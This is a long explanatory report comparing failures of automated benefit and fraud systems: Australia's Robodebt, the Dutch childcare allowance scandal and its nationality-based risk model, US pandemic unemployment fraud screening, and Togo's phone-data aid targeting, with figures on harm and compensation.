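Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Human Services, realised that the new process did not collect the information needed to investigate a discrepancy properly. In 2016 she raised this with an internal help desk, her supervisor and more senior managers, and in January 2017 she wrote to Campbell. Holmes found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns. On the day Taylor wrote, Campbell assured staff by email that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts.

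In September 2016 Human Services went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. It had once reviewed that many files in a year. In December and January the press ran many stories about people whose debts were demonstrably wrong. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, explaining why averaging produced errors.

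Tudge made the system easier to use, but he did not stop the averaging, and claimants still had to disprove debts. The government also responded to individual complainants through the media. Holmes described Tudge's use of claimants' information to deflect criticism as an abuse of power.

Several people died by suicide after Human Services claimed they owed money. Holmes heard from the mothers of two young men who had died, and discussed a third death that appeared to have resulted from a 2017 letter. By July 2017 Tudge knew of at least two deaths in which relatives considered the scheme a factor. He had requested an investigation into one, but did not order a comprehensive review of the scheme.

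### Misleading the Ombudsman

Human Services did not seek legal advice on its use of averaging until an acting secretary requested it in January 2017. According to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023), one of the department's lawyers told a senior colleague that the arguments in favour were "weak" and urged her to consult the government's own law office, the Australian Government Solicitor. Royal Commissioner Catherine Holmes found that the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, then had the work stopped because she feared that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, might learn that the scheme was unlawful.

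The Ombudsman had just opened an inquiry. Officials from Social Services met his staff on 16 January and did not mention the 2014 advice. They then asked one of the lawyers who wrote it to reconsider the question. She advised that the department could use averaging "as a last resort" if a claimant had not provided information, but she cited no legislation or case to support this. Holmes concluded that the new advice was wrong and that a colleague had pressured the lawyer.

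Social Services gave the Ombudsman the new advice but withheld the old advice. When he asked again, it provided both and claimed that Human Services had since changed the scheme to let people correct the tax data, although that had always been part of the plan. The Ombudsman decided not to question the legality of averaging in his April 2017 report, and concluded that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available. Ministers cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

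He returned to the question in a draft follow-up report in February 2019. Renée Leon, who had replaced Campbell as secretary of Human Services, told him that the legal position was "not uncertain", and he removed the section. On 27 March the Australian Government Solicitor advised her department that averaging had no legal basis in a case then before the Federal Court. Leon did not correct what she had told him.

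### From tribunal rulings to the Federal Court

Claimants could also challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Its members set aside several debts based on averaged income in 2016 and 2017, and on 8 March 2017 one held that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence of a debt. Human Services recalculated those debts as directed, but it neither appealed nor applied the rulings to anyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, which made them easier for the department to ignore. Bill Shorten, a minister in the next government, later counted 156 tribunal decisions against the department on averaging.

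Terry Carney, a former tribunal member, criticised the scheme's legal basis in an article in April 2018. His article and another tribunal ruling led officials at Social Services to consult an outside law firm, Clayton Utz. By the end of the scheme, the government had received at least five significant pieces of legal advice.

| Date | Adviser | View of averaging | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|
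| Late 2014 | Social Services' lawyers | Possibly inconsistent with the law | Left it out of the budget proposal |
| January 2017 | Social Services' lawyers | Acceptable as a last resort | Gave it to the Ombudsman |
| August 2018 | Clayton Utz | Not permissible | Paid for the draft but never had it finalised |
| March 2019 | Australian Government Solicitor | No legal basis where earnings had varied | Continued averaging and sought another opinion |
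| September 2019 | Solicitor-General | Insufficient without evidence of steady earnings | Stopped relying on it alone after two months |

The 2019 advice came about because two claimants, with lawyers' help, went to the Federal Court. Madeleine Masterton filed her case in February. Human Services recalculated her debt from other evidence and reduced it to zero, hoping to end the case without having to defend averaging before a judge. Craig Storen, a former general manager, told the Royal Commission that the department still believed averaging was valid at the time. Holmes asked why, if so, the department had not let the court decide, as reported in InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022).

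Deanna Amato filed a second case in June. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, gave his opinion on 24 September, but Leon did not tell the minister for five weeks. On 19 November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged tax data. It then settled with Amato and accepted a court declaration that such data could not establish that a debt existed. The government avoided a contested ruling in both cases. It closed the scheme completely in June 2020.

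### Refunds and compensation

Claimants began a class action on the same day as the November announcement. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the claimants' case for the return of their money. The government agreed to refund everything people had repaid on debts that involved averaging and to cancel what they still owed. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. Holmes put the total value of the debts written off at A$1.751 billion. That figure is so close to the total amount raised that it apparently includes the refunded debts. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised in June 2020, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

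The government settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, adding A$112 million in compensation for around 400,000 people, an average of roughly A$280 each. Of these people, 54% received less than A$300 and a quarter received less than A$50, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million, which took the cost past A$2.4 billion. That total must include refunded or cancelled debts, because the two compensation payments come to A$587 million.

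The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’* (2023) puts the number of victims at 433,000, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000. Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal* says 526,000 people were asked to repay money they did not owe. A lower figure of 381,000 counts only people who received refunds.

It is also unclear how many people owed nothing. Some claimants had misreported their earnings, often because their pay periods did not match the fortnights they had to report on. Cancelling an averaged debt withdrew the unlawful demand but did not determine whether the person had been overpaid. Michigan similarly left this question open when it reversed fraud findings based on averaged income in cases where employers could not supply weekly wages.

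### What happened to the officials

Holmes referred Morrison, Campbell, Withnell and three other officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter of her report. A deputy commissioner led the investigation, which began in April 2025, because the head of the commission had a conflict of interest involving one of the six. The commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials preparing the 2015 cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson, a former deputy secretary of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

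The commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors. It found too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, because criminal courts could not use key admissions made during its investigation. It also made no recommendations, saying the government had already carried out Holmes's proposals on budget procedures and dealings with the Ombudsman.

The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, of corrupt conduct. Holmes had found that Campbell knew the budget proposal was misleading and stayed silent, and that Morrison allowed the cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why legislation was no longer needed. The anti-corruption commission said Morrison failed to notice the problem because of shortcomings in the departments, according to AAP's *Grossly disappointing robodebt victim's despair*.

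In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) argued that the anti-corruption inquiry had also vindicated his evidence that income averaging was a longstanding practice. Holmes had rejected that evidence as untrue. Officials had averaged income before 2015, but usually with a claimant's agreement or other evidence. The inquiry was narrower than the Royal Commission, as it examined whether six people had acted corruptly in specific events in 2015, 2017 and 2018 and did not reconsider the scheme as a whole.

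## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: a harsh law combined with a risk score

Unlike Robodebt, which charged people for debts that averaging had created, the Dutch tax office often started from a real but minor fault, such as a missing signature or a partly unpaid bill. It then demanded that parents repay a whole year's childcare allowance, and it treated many of them as fraudsters. From 2013, it also used a risk score to choose which applications its staff would check.

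Parliament investigated twice. For *Unprecedented injustice* (House of Representatives of the States General, 2020), a committee questioned ministers and officials under oath about what they had known and why the policy lasted so long. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and the law"; House of Representatives, 2024) examined how such a policy could have developed.

### An allowance paid in advance

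The Dutch state pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. In 2021 the share ranged from a third for high-income families to 96% for some low-income families, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The tax office's Benefits department pays the allowance in advance, calculates the final entitlement after the year ends, and reclaims any excess. Low-income families receive the largest allowances, so they also face the largest repayment demands.

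Parents could make a mistake in many ways. They needed a signed contract stating the hourly rate, the number of hours and the duration, and everyone involved had to sign any change. They also had to prove that they had paid their own share of the bill, the personal contribution. Until 2011 the tax office had an inadequate computer system and could check claims only afterwards, sometimes five years later.

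The Council of State advises on Dutch bills and is also the country's highest administrative court. In 2004 it recommended a hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet rejected it, essentially because the tax office had to process benefits mechanically and exceptions would interfere with that. Parliament passed the law without the clause.

### How a €500 gap became a €9,000 debt

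In 2009 the tax office asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could cancel the entire allowance of a parent who had not paid the personal contribution. He advised that it could reduce the allowance instead and should judge each case on its merits, but considered full cancellation "arguable". The tax office chose full cancellation because it regarded these parents as fraudsters. It later applied this "all or nothing" rule to administrative errors as well.

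The decree that ended the practice, Ministerie van Financiën's *Verzamelbesluit Toeslagen* (2019), contains a worked example. A childcare provider charges a family €10,000 for the year. The family receives €9,000 (90%) in advance and should add €1,000 of its own. It adds only €500, so the provider receives €9,500.

| | All-or-nothing rule | Proportionate rule from October 2019 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Allowance received in advance | €9,000 | €9,000 |
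| Allowance due | €0 | €8,550 (90% of €9,500) |
| Amount to repay | €9,000 | €450 |

The €9,000 subsidy was meant to cover 90% of the family's childcare bill, and the family spent all of it on childcare. Under the old rule, the family had to repay the full amount. It also still owed the provider €500.

A family that could not afford this could ask for a personal payment plan, with instalments based on its finances. After two years it no longer had to make repayments, although the tax office could deduct any remaining debt from benefits and tax rebates for another three years. But the tax office refused such a plan if it thought the debt probably resulted from intent or gross negligence. The family in the example would then have had to pay €375 a month for 24 months, whatever its income. If it fell behind, the tax office could seize its car or force the sale of its home, and there was generally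 no time limit on collection. This judgement could also disqualify people from debt counselling.

The tax office applied this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. The government later checked a random sample and judged the label unjustified in 94% of cases by the standards of 2020. In those cases, the file lacked clear evidence or a proper reason, or the tax office had not told the parents its grounds. The tax office had no adequate basis for accusing these parents, though this does not prove that all of them were honest.

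In February 2016 an official memo proposed applying the label automatically to anyone who owed more than €3,000, to clear a backlog of 7,000 requests for payment plans. Amnesty International describes this as the tax office's practice. The 2020 inquiry confirmed that the office used a financial threshold, but could not establish what happened to this proposal. With such a threshold, the all-or-nothing rule could itself turn a parent into a suspected cheat. The family in the example would have owed more than €3,000 only because the tax office reclaimed the full €9,000 instead of €450.

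Some families lost a year's allowance over much smaller sums. One parent had childcare costs of €11,891 in 2013 and could prove payment of all but €115.44, yet the tax office set the allowance for the whole year at zero. At a hearing in October 2018, the judge was critical because bank statements in the file appeared to show that the parent had paid the invoices, according to government answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The tax office lost the case in April 2019.

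### The Bulgarian fraud and the pursuit of whole groups

In spring 2013 Dutch media exposed a gang that had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed housing and healthcare benefits in their names. The political reaction also affected childcare allowance. Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister responsible for the tax office, told its Benefits staff in person that enough was enough. The cabinet created an anti-fraud committee, chaired by Prime Minister Mark Rutte, which demanded a hard line.

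That autumn the committee prepared a letter to parliament that distinguished fraud from honest mistakes and promised proportionate action. The 2020 inquiry found that the committee had almost no influence over the tax office, whose campaign was already well under way. Rutte acknowledged that the committee's emphasis on toughness might have made officials feel they could cross boundaries.

Financial targets added to the pressure. The Benefits department received €25 million for extra checks but had to recoup that amount every year by reducing the benefits it awarded incorrectly. Weekers testified that he knew about this "business case" but not how the department would recover the money. The 2024 House of Representatives inquiry concluded that the proceeds gave agencies a reason to look for more fraud, even where none existed.

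In summer 2013 the tax office also set up a team known as CAF to find "facilitators", people who organised fraud on a large scale. The team often investigated childminding agencies. When it suspected one, the Benefits department could stop the allowances of all the agency's clients before looking at any individual family, and then search their paperwork for faults. Senior officials spoke of an "80/20" approach, which assumed that 80% of a group was in the wrong, but they had no figures to support this.

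In a case called CAF 11, the tax office consulted investigators and prosecutors and concluded that there was no evidence of fraud at the childcare agency, but it continued to pursue the parents. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 of these families in August 2017, but the responsible ministers regarded CAF 11 as an isolated case until 2019.

Officials sometimes used nationality to select groups for scrutiny, independently of the risk score. Amnesty International reports that after an alert about possible fraud by 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. On an order form from July 2013, officials also requested a monthly list of every applicant's nationality to detect sudden increases in claims from particular groups. An employee later deleted the results, so it is unclear how often staff ran the search or how they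 used the results.

### What the risk classification model did

The most detailed account of the score is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). The tax office began using the risk classification model in 2013. The model estimated the risk that a new application, or a change to an existing one, was incorrect, not whether the parent intended to cheat.

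The tax office trained the model on past applications that it had classed as correct or incorrect. The resulting scorecard assigned points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and its childcare centre, and the total became a score between 0 and 1. Officials called the model "self-learning" because they regularly retrained it on new examples. If they counted applications with small administrative faults as incorrect, they would have trained the model to detect families who struggled with paperwork as well as those trying to deceive.

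One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The model treated Dutch citizens with a second nationality as Dutch. According to the director of Benefits, not having Dutch citizenship raised the risk, although an application needed several unfavourable indicators to reach a high score. The two possible answers were nine points apart on the May 2018 scorecard. The tax office said it had used the indicator since 2013, and documents confirm its use from March 2016 to October 2018. The office then removed it because retraining the model showed that it no longer helped predict errors.

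Nationality has some bearing on entitlement, since foreigners must be living in the Netherlands lawfully to qualify, but the model did not check whether they were. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that a less intrusive method was available and that the nationality indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. Its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) fined the finance minister €2.75 million for violating data protection law. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship was not the same as using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty reasonably rejected this distinction, because the model treated people differently depending on whether they had Dutch nationality.

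Officials who reviewed a selected application could not see which indicators had raised its score. One employee told the data protection authority that the model ranked a month's applications and the 100 riskiest went to staff. The tax office said staff checked, in principle, every application that scored above 0.8, plus the highest-scoring ones below that.

Selection could delay a decision and therefore the payment of a new amount. Staff usually asked the parent for documents before assessing the claim, and the tax office paid the arrears if they approved it. Amnesty says benefits were suspended immediately, but it cites the same report by the data protection authority, which mentions only possible delays. Parents who did not satisfy the reviewer faced much worse, because the reviewer applied the all-or-nothing rule and could label them fraudsters. When parents asked what was wrong with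 their evidence, the tax office often did not tell them.

### Eight years of deference in the courts

Parents could appeal, but from 2011 the Council of State upheld the all-or-nothing rule. The judges held that parents who could not show they had paid the full cost of childcare were entitled to nothing for that year. The benefits law then made those parents liable for the entire overpayment. The judges found nothing in the law that allowed the tax office to reduce the debt, so they refused to consider whether the demand was proportionate.

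The second step would have done little harm by itself. In the earlier example, the family would only have had to repay all of the €450 it was overpaid. The first step turned the whole €9,000 into an overpayment, which the 2020 inquiry found the law did not explicitly require. The inquiry concluded that the tax office and the judges had reinforced each other. The tax office sought court approval for its strict reading, then treated the rulings as proof that it had no choice.

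The court later reviewed its own record in *Verslag van de werkgroep juridische reflectie* (Raad van State, 2021). It ruled in about 1,600 childcare allowance cases from 2009 to 2020. The tax office had set the allowance at zero in about 1,000 of them, largely under the all-or-nothing rule. The court normally scheduled 30 minutes for a hearing before a single judge.

Judges made some exceptions before they abandoned the rule. In March 2017 they protected a parent who had stopped paying for childcare after the tax office unlawfully cut off her allowance mid-year. That November they ruled that an incomplete contract was acceptable if other documents clearly showed the hours, rate and payments.

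The court reversed its position on 23 October 2019, before the government or parliament had changed the rules. In one of that day's rulings, which Drahmann and Jongkind (2020) annotated, it explained that the many cases over the years had shown how serious and widespread the financial consequences were. The tax office had argued that a milder rule would encourage parents to overstate their costs in the hope of not being checked. The judges agreed that deterrence mattered but did not accept that it justified cancelling the whole allowance.

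Their new reading did not help everyone who faced a large demand. Barkhuysen and van Emmerik discuss a 2018 ruling about a mother whom the tax office had told to repay €14,853 for one year because her husband lived abroad, not because she had left a bill unpaid. The court found no interference with her right to family life.

### An algorithm scandal or a failure of law and politics?

Amnesty International made the strongest case for calling this an algorithm scandal. Its press release, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), presented the false accusations against tens of thousands of parents as a result of racial profiling by the system. The full study was more cautious and called the model a "small but important" part of the scandal.

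The government and both inquiries blamed the law and the people who applied it more than the risk score. When Ministerie van Financiën (2020) apologised to parents, it cited biased fraud work, a lack of humanity in the Benefits department, harsh rules and political pressure. The 2020 inquiry criticised ministers, officials, parliament and judges, but said little about how much the score contributed because parliament had left nationality-based risk profiles out of its remit. The 2024 inquiry examined data use and found violations of privacy and equal treatment. It listed these alongside badly designed laws, budget cuts, the treatment of mistakes as fraud, and the failure of all three branches of government to protect people. It also blamed MPs and journalists for pushing for tougher fraud policy.

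The timing and scale support the second view. The tax office adopted the all-or-nothing rule in 2009, four years before it introduced the model. If the model sent about 100 applications a month to staff, it selected about 1,200 a year, while around 583,000 households received the allowance. That would be too few to account for most of the tens of thousands of victims. The number is uncertain, however, because the tax office's other description is based on a score of 0.8.

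The risk score still affected which parents suffered. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all childcare allowance applications from 2014 and 2018. Parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to be selected for some kind of supervision (NL Times, *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often in tax office's fraud witch*, 2022), and the gaps were wider for particular methods. Equinet gives the odds ratios, which compare the odds of selection for people of foreign descent with those for people of Dutch descent, with 1 meaning no difference.

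| Method | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Risk classification model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| CAF group investigations | 16.10 | Not available |
| Intent or gross negligence label | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| Fraud blacklist | 5.25 | 3.90 |

In 2014, the disparity was almost twice as large for the group investigations, which people directed, as for the model. The citizenship indicator alone cannot explain the model's ratio, because some of the other indicators may have differed between the two groups.

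Without the model, fewer families of foreign descent might have faced a check, but the tax office would still have reclaimed a full year's allowance wherever it found a fault. Under the proportionate rule, a family flagged by the same model might have faced a delay and a debt of €450. The law, as the tax office and the courts read it, therefore explains the size of the debts much better than the score does. The discriminatory selection was a separate wrong, and would have been wrong even if every demand had been modest.

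### The families and their compensation

The cabinet resigned in January 2021, after promising at least €30,000 to every parent whom the tax office had wrongly accused of fraud. By June, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received compensation, according to Amnesty International. In December, Dutch News' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021) reported only about 15,000 payments. Even at the lower count, compensation would have cost at least €450 million at an early stage.

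Almost 70,000 parents had applied for compensation when applications closed at the end of 2023, and the government has accepted more than half of them as victims. The minimum payments alone would therefore exceed €1 billion, and many parents are also claiming for larger individual losses. The compensation process was still under way in January 2026, when the finance ministry had a junior minister specifically for redress and benefits.

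Between 2015 and 2021, the authorities placed more than 1,600 children of affected parents in care, according to Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office. The debts may not have caused all of these placements, since families in the scandal were more likely than average to have low incomes and other difficulties. In 2022 the office compared affected families with similar ones and found no evidence that the scandal had made child protection measures more likely overall. A comparison of averages cannot rule out that debt, eviction or stress contributed to the removal of particular children.

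The government is still investigating how the tax office used nationality elsewhere. Ministerie van Financiën's *Risico Analyse Model (RAM) bij de Belastingdienst* (2026) reports to parliament on another risk model, which had produced spreadsheets based on nationality and postcode. In May 2026 a state commission on discrimination and racism recommended pausing data-driven profiling in fraud enforcement until safeguards were in place, NL Times reported.

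## The pandemic surge: American unemployment insurance and Togo's Novissi

The Michigan, Australian and Dutch systems failed without a sudden rush of claims. The closest test so far of eligibility decisions during sudden mass unemployment came in 2020 and 2021, when the coronavirus pandemic closed businesses. In Nevada, which depends on tourism, claims rose from about 20,000 a week to 200,000, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*. Michigan normally received about 5,000 claims a week, and its worst week of the 2008 recession brought 77,000. In spring 2020 it received more than 388,000 in a single week, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA releases report on potential fraud exposure* (2020).

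American agencies paid billions of dollars to criminals and also cut off people who were entitled to benefits, sometimes in the same state. The government of Togo, in West Africa, had far less information about people's incomes and used a machine-learning model to choose whom to pay.

### Pay first or check first

In March 2020 Congress passed the CARES Act, which added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and created a programme for self-employed people and others whom ordinary unemployment insurance does not cover. Many of them had no employer to confirm that they had lost work, so the Act let them certify their own eligibility. States also had to backdate these claims. As a result, a new claimant in Michigan could receive a first payment of more than $19,000, compared with $1,448 before the pandemic, according to a Deloitte review published by the Michigan Department of Labor and Economic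 Opportunity (2020).

States could not check every claim before paying. At its usual pace, Michigan would have needed at least a year to settle the 640,000 identity queries it faced in May 2020. But if a state paid first, it would also pay anyone who applied with a stolen name and Social Security number. In its guidance, the federal government told states to prioritize speed, according to the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General. WCMU's *Auditor General's report shows $3.9 billion in UIA overpayments* (2021) reports that Michigan's agency explained to the governor's office in April 2020 the choice between fast payment and the risk of overpayment. Politicians mostly complained about delay. In June, 20 state representatives called for the agency's leaders to be replaced because people were waiting weeks for an answer.

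### How Michigan's fraud filter failed

Michigan screened new claims with software called Fraud Manager, which applied six main criteria and held suspicious claims for an investigator. On 13 April 2020 the agency switched off every criterion except a check for suspicious bank routing numbers, because officials believed the filters were stopping too many legitimate claims. They also dropped a comparison with driving licence records, which had flagged people who held a licence from another state, mistyped a number or changed their name when they married. The agency had already moved its investigators to other work, such as answering phones.

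Meanwhile, a programming mistake let claims bypass the software. Fraud Manager ran in the evening, after the day's claims had arrived. This was early enough while employers had 10 working days to dispute a claim before the agency paid it. But on 31 March the agency abolished that wait, and soon afterwards it allowed more backdating. A claimant could then apply, certify several past weeks and trigger a payment on the same day, before the evening check. Staff realised this only in mid-May, after finding suspicious payments, including payments on six claims to one bank account. They stopped all payments on 19 May and corrected the sequence that day. The agency estimated that it might have paid $1.5 billion on higher-risk claims before screening them.

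The agency later argued that the software would have caught fraudulent claims that state auditors examined if the sequence had been right, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Performance Audit Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023). This is doubtful for many claims filed after 13 April, because Fraud Manager was by then applying only one of its six criteria. The deliberate change and the mistake overlapped for five weeks, so their costs are hard to separate.

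Some of the alleged fraud involved people inside the agency. Federal prosecutors accused a contractor of releasing more than $2 million on fraudulent claims. The agency had dismissed her in June but discovered almost two weeks later that she could still use its system. Prosecutors also accused a claims examiner of overriding the computer's fraud stops.

In May the agency reversed course and stopped payment on 640,000 claims because it had difficulty verifying the claimants' identities. It had already been paying 340,000 of them. To reduce the backlog, it let people answer identity questions by phone. In late June it also released claims with certain types of identity query, for which it estimated fraud rates of 7% to 8%. The agency paid some of these claims that later proved to be fraudulent.

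Many investigations then remained open for years. On 8 December 2022 the agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had made no payments in nearly 80% of them, according to an audit reported in Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Unemployment agency undercalculated penalties for fraud*. Withholding money was right when the claimant was an impostor, but a genuine claimant could have gone unpaid for more than two years, and the total does not show how many of these cases involved genuine claimants.

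The auditors also found that the agency had set fraud penalties too low about half the time and might have missed $840 million. Nobody had programmed MiDAS, the system behind the earlier false fraud findings, to impose the required penalties on claims under the federal pandemic programmes.

### California's frozen claims

In December 2020 California's Employment Development Department hired a contractor to look for signs of fraud in nearly 10 million pandemic claims. The department identified the contractor as Thomson Reuters in a response published in the California State Auditor's *Employment Development Department*. The contractor flagged 1.1 million claims, and the department stopped paying them without warning and told claimants to prove their identity through the online service ID.me.

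The Legislative Analyst's Office, the California legislature's nonpartisan adviser, reported in *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) that 600,000 of the flagged claims, more than half, turned out to be legitimate. These claimants went without benefits for several weeks. If all of them were still claiming an average benefit of about $330 a week, the freeze withheld nearly $200 million from them each week.

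The other 500,000 claims were not necessarily fraudulent. By mid-February 2021, about 454,000 people had never opened the email telling them to verify their identity, and 71,000 had given up or been unable to verify it, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*. An impostor might ignore such an email, but so might a genuine claimant who had little reason to reply because their benefits had run out. At least 55% of the contractor's flags were therefore false positives. The Legislative Analyst's Office suggested that the department could have given people 30 days to prove their identity before cutting them off.

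The department's own paperwork affected even more people. During the pandemic it disqualified 3.4 million claims, about one in four, for failing to respond to requests for information, mostly identity documents. At the time, each field office had about 450 pounds of unopened mail, and fewer than 1% of callers reached staff. About 200,000 people appealed, and the appeals board overturned the decision in 78% of those cases. People with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate might have been lower if everyone had appealed. Even so, the 156,000 successful appeals show that the department wrongly disqualified many people under this rule.

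Strict checks did not keep fraud out either. The California State Auditor found in January 2021 that the state had paid more than $10 billion on claims it later considered possibly fraudulent. Over 1,700 claims had come from a single address. The state's employment department had accidentally removed a safeguard for four months, and in that time paid $1 billion to people whose identities it had doubted. It then had Bank of America freeze 344,000 accounts, with no plan for helping the legitimate claimants affected.

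A review team appointed by the governor had already concluded in September 2020 that the department's anti-fraud measures delayed everyone's payments without preventing fraud. About 40% of applications went to staff for manual processing, in some cases because a claimant had given a middle initial instead of a full middle name. Checking for such mismatches does little to stop an impostor who has copied the victim's details exactly.

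### Stolen identities and claimants' errors

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, estimated that fraud accounted for between $100 billion and $135 billion of unemployment benefits from April 2020 to May 2023, or 11% to 15% of the total paid. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) bases this range on a sample of payments and a statistical model. The Department of Labor thought the estimate was probably too high. Its inspector general had put the figure at over $76 billion. By May 2023, states had identified only $5.3 billion of fraudulent overpayments and recovered $1.2 billion of that.

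States also identified about $50 billion in overpayments that they did not classify as fraud. Improper payments, a broader official measure that includes mistakes by claimants and agencies, rose from $8.0 billion in fiscal 2020 to $78.1 billion in fiscal 2021, according to GAO.

The criminal gangs mostly stole identities. In May 2020 the US Secret Service warned states about a Nigerian ring claiming benefits with the personal details of emergency workers, government staff and school employees. Bridge Michigan reported that Deloitte later estimated Michigan had paid $2.8 billion to likely impostors and $5.7 billion to real people who had probably lied about their circumstances. The state's agency said that over 99% of the impostor fraud took place in the first 90 days of the pandemic.

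The larger figure is harder to trust because it depends on judging claimants' intent, which Michigan had often got wrong before. The agency had also misled some claimants about the rules. State auditors estimated that it had overpaid $3.9 billion on pandemic claims after using unauthorised eligibility guidelines. Claimants who truthfully gave a reason that the agency accepted but federal law did not had not committed fraud. In 2022 the agency waived more than 76,000 overpayments worth $555 million, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023). It also suspended collection on claims filed since March 2020.

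WGVU News (2021) reported that after Michigan restored its checks, likely impostor fraud fell from 9.7% of payments to 0.46%, and likely misrepresentation fell from 20.1% to 0.11%. The state credited its new controls and said it had avoided $43.7 billion in fraud, more than the $34.5 billion it paid in benefits over the same period. Any genuine claims that the controls blocked would inflate the state's estimate of avoided fraud.

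In California, weak federal rules seem to explain much of the fraud. The state attributed $18.7 billion, or 94%, of suspected unemployment fraud to the temporary federal programmes, which lacked the basic safeguards of regular unemployment insurance. That was about 13% of the $146 billion those programmes paid out. The state suspected fraud in only about 4% of its $35 billion of regular benefits, and the Legislative Analyst's Office thought even that was too high because the state's unemployment department had counted people as frauds if they did not respond. The same department ran both kinds of programme, so its staff and computers alone cannot explain the difference.

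### Delays and appeals

Despite pressure to pay quickly, 48 of the 53 state and territorial agencies failed to pay regular claims on time in the first year after the CARES Act, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found. At least 6.2 million workers waited a month or more for pandemic-related benefits. In California the delays affected about 5 million people. *GDOL's unemployment insurance pandemic response*, a state audit, found that Georgia paid half of its claims within three weeks but took more than 120 days to make about 37,400 first payments.

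The delays outlasted the first wave of claims. In June 2021, more than 14% of recipients had waited at least 70 days for a first payment, compared with under 1% before the pandemic, NECN reported. States had still not fully recovered by fiscal 2023. They made 69.1% of first payments within the federal limit of 14 or 21 days that year, up from 61.2% the year before but well below the 87% standard, according to *Building Resilience* (2025).

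States with modernised computer systems set up the new federal programmes significantly faster, according to an inspector general's audit described in Route Fifty's *Labor Department IG* (2021). Michigan was among the quickest states to pay, but partly because it dropped checks.

Appeals created a second queue because fewer people were qualified to decide them. Nevada accumulated more than 40,000 undecided appeals. Each needed a referee who knew state and federal law, and a hearing could last five hours. The state could hire temporary staff to answer phones much more easily than it could find new referees, and it later turned to generative AI to draft the referees' decisions.

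### How Togo chose whom to pay

Togo launched its emergency cash programme, Novissi ("solidarity" in Ewé), on 8 April 2020. People registered by mobile phone and received about $10 every two weeks as mobile money, without meeting an official. The government had no register of household incomes, so it used a voter register that listed people's occupations and home areas. It first paid informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé, where lockdowns had stopped them from working. About 510,000 people received payments in this phase.

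For the next phase, the government and the charity GiveDirectly wanted to reach the poorest people in the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest administrative areas. They had enough money for only 29% of the people there. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues developed a two-step method for choosing recipients, which they describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022).

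First, they used published wealth estimates derived from satellite images to find the poorest cantons. Then they estimated how poor each mobile subscriber was from the two phone companies' records. These records included the time, length and location of calls, and mobile data and mobile money use, according to *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024).

To train the model, the researchers surveyed thousands of subscribers by phone in September 2020 and asked what they owned and how they lived. From the answers they calculated a proxy means test score, which estimates a household's consumption using facts that are easier to collect, such as its possessions. The model learned which patterns of phone use went with a low score, then ranked subscribers outside the survey.

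The researchers used 8,915 survey responses to compare the model with other ways of choosing the same number of recipients.

| Method in the 100 poorest cantons | Share of the poorest 29% missed |
|---|---:|
| Phone data and machine learning | 53% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% |
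| Random choice | 70% |
| Informal occupations, as in the first phase | 78% |

The model was the best available method, but it missed 53% of the target group. Because it selected exactly as many people as the group contained, the same share of those it selected were outside the group. Most of these people were probably still poor, since more than half of Togo's population lived below the international poverty line. The comparison is also limited by the accuracy of the proxy means test, which explained about 48% of the variation in household consumption.

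The first phase looks worst in the table partly because it had a different purpose. It aimed to help people who had just lost their work, and they were not always the poorest. The phone model estimated poverty and was not trained to detect a sudden loss of income. The researchers suggested that changes in phone use might reveal such a loss, but they did not test this.

### Where the model was weaker

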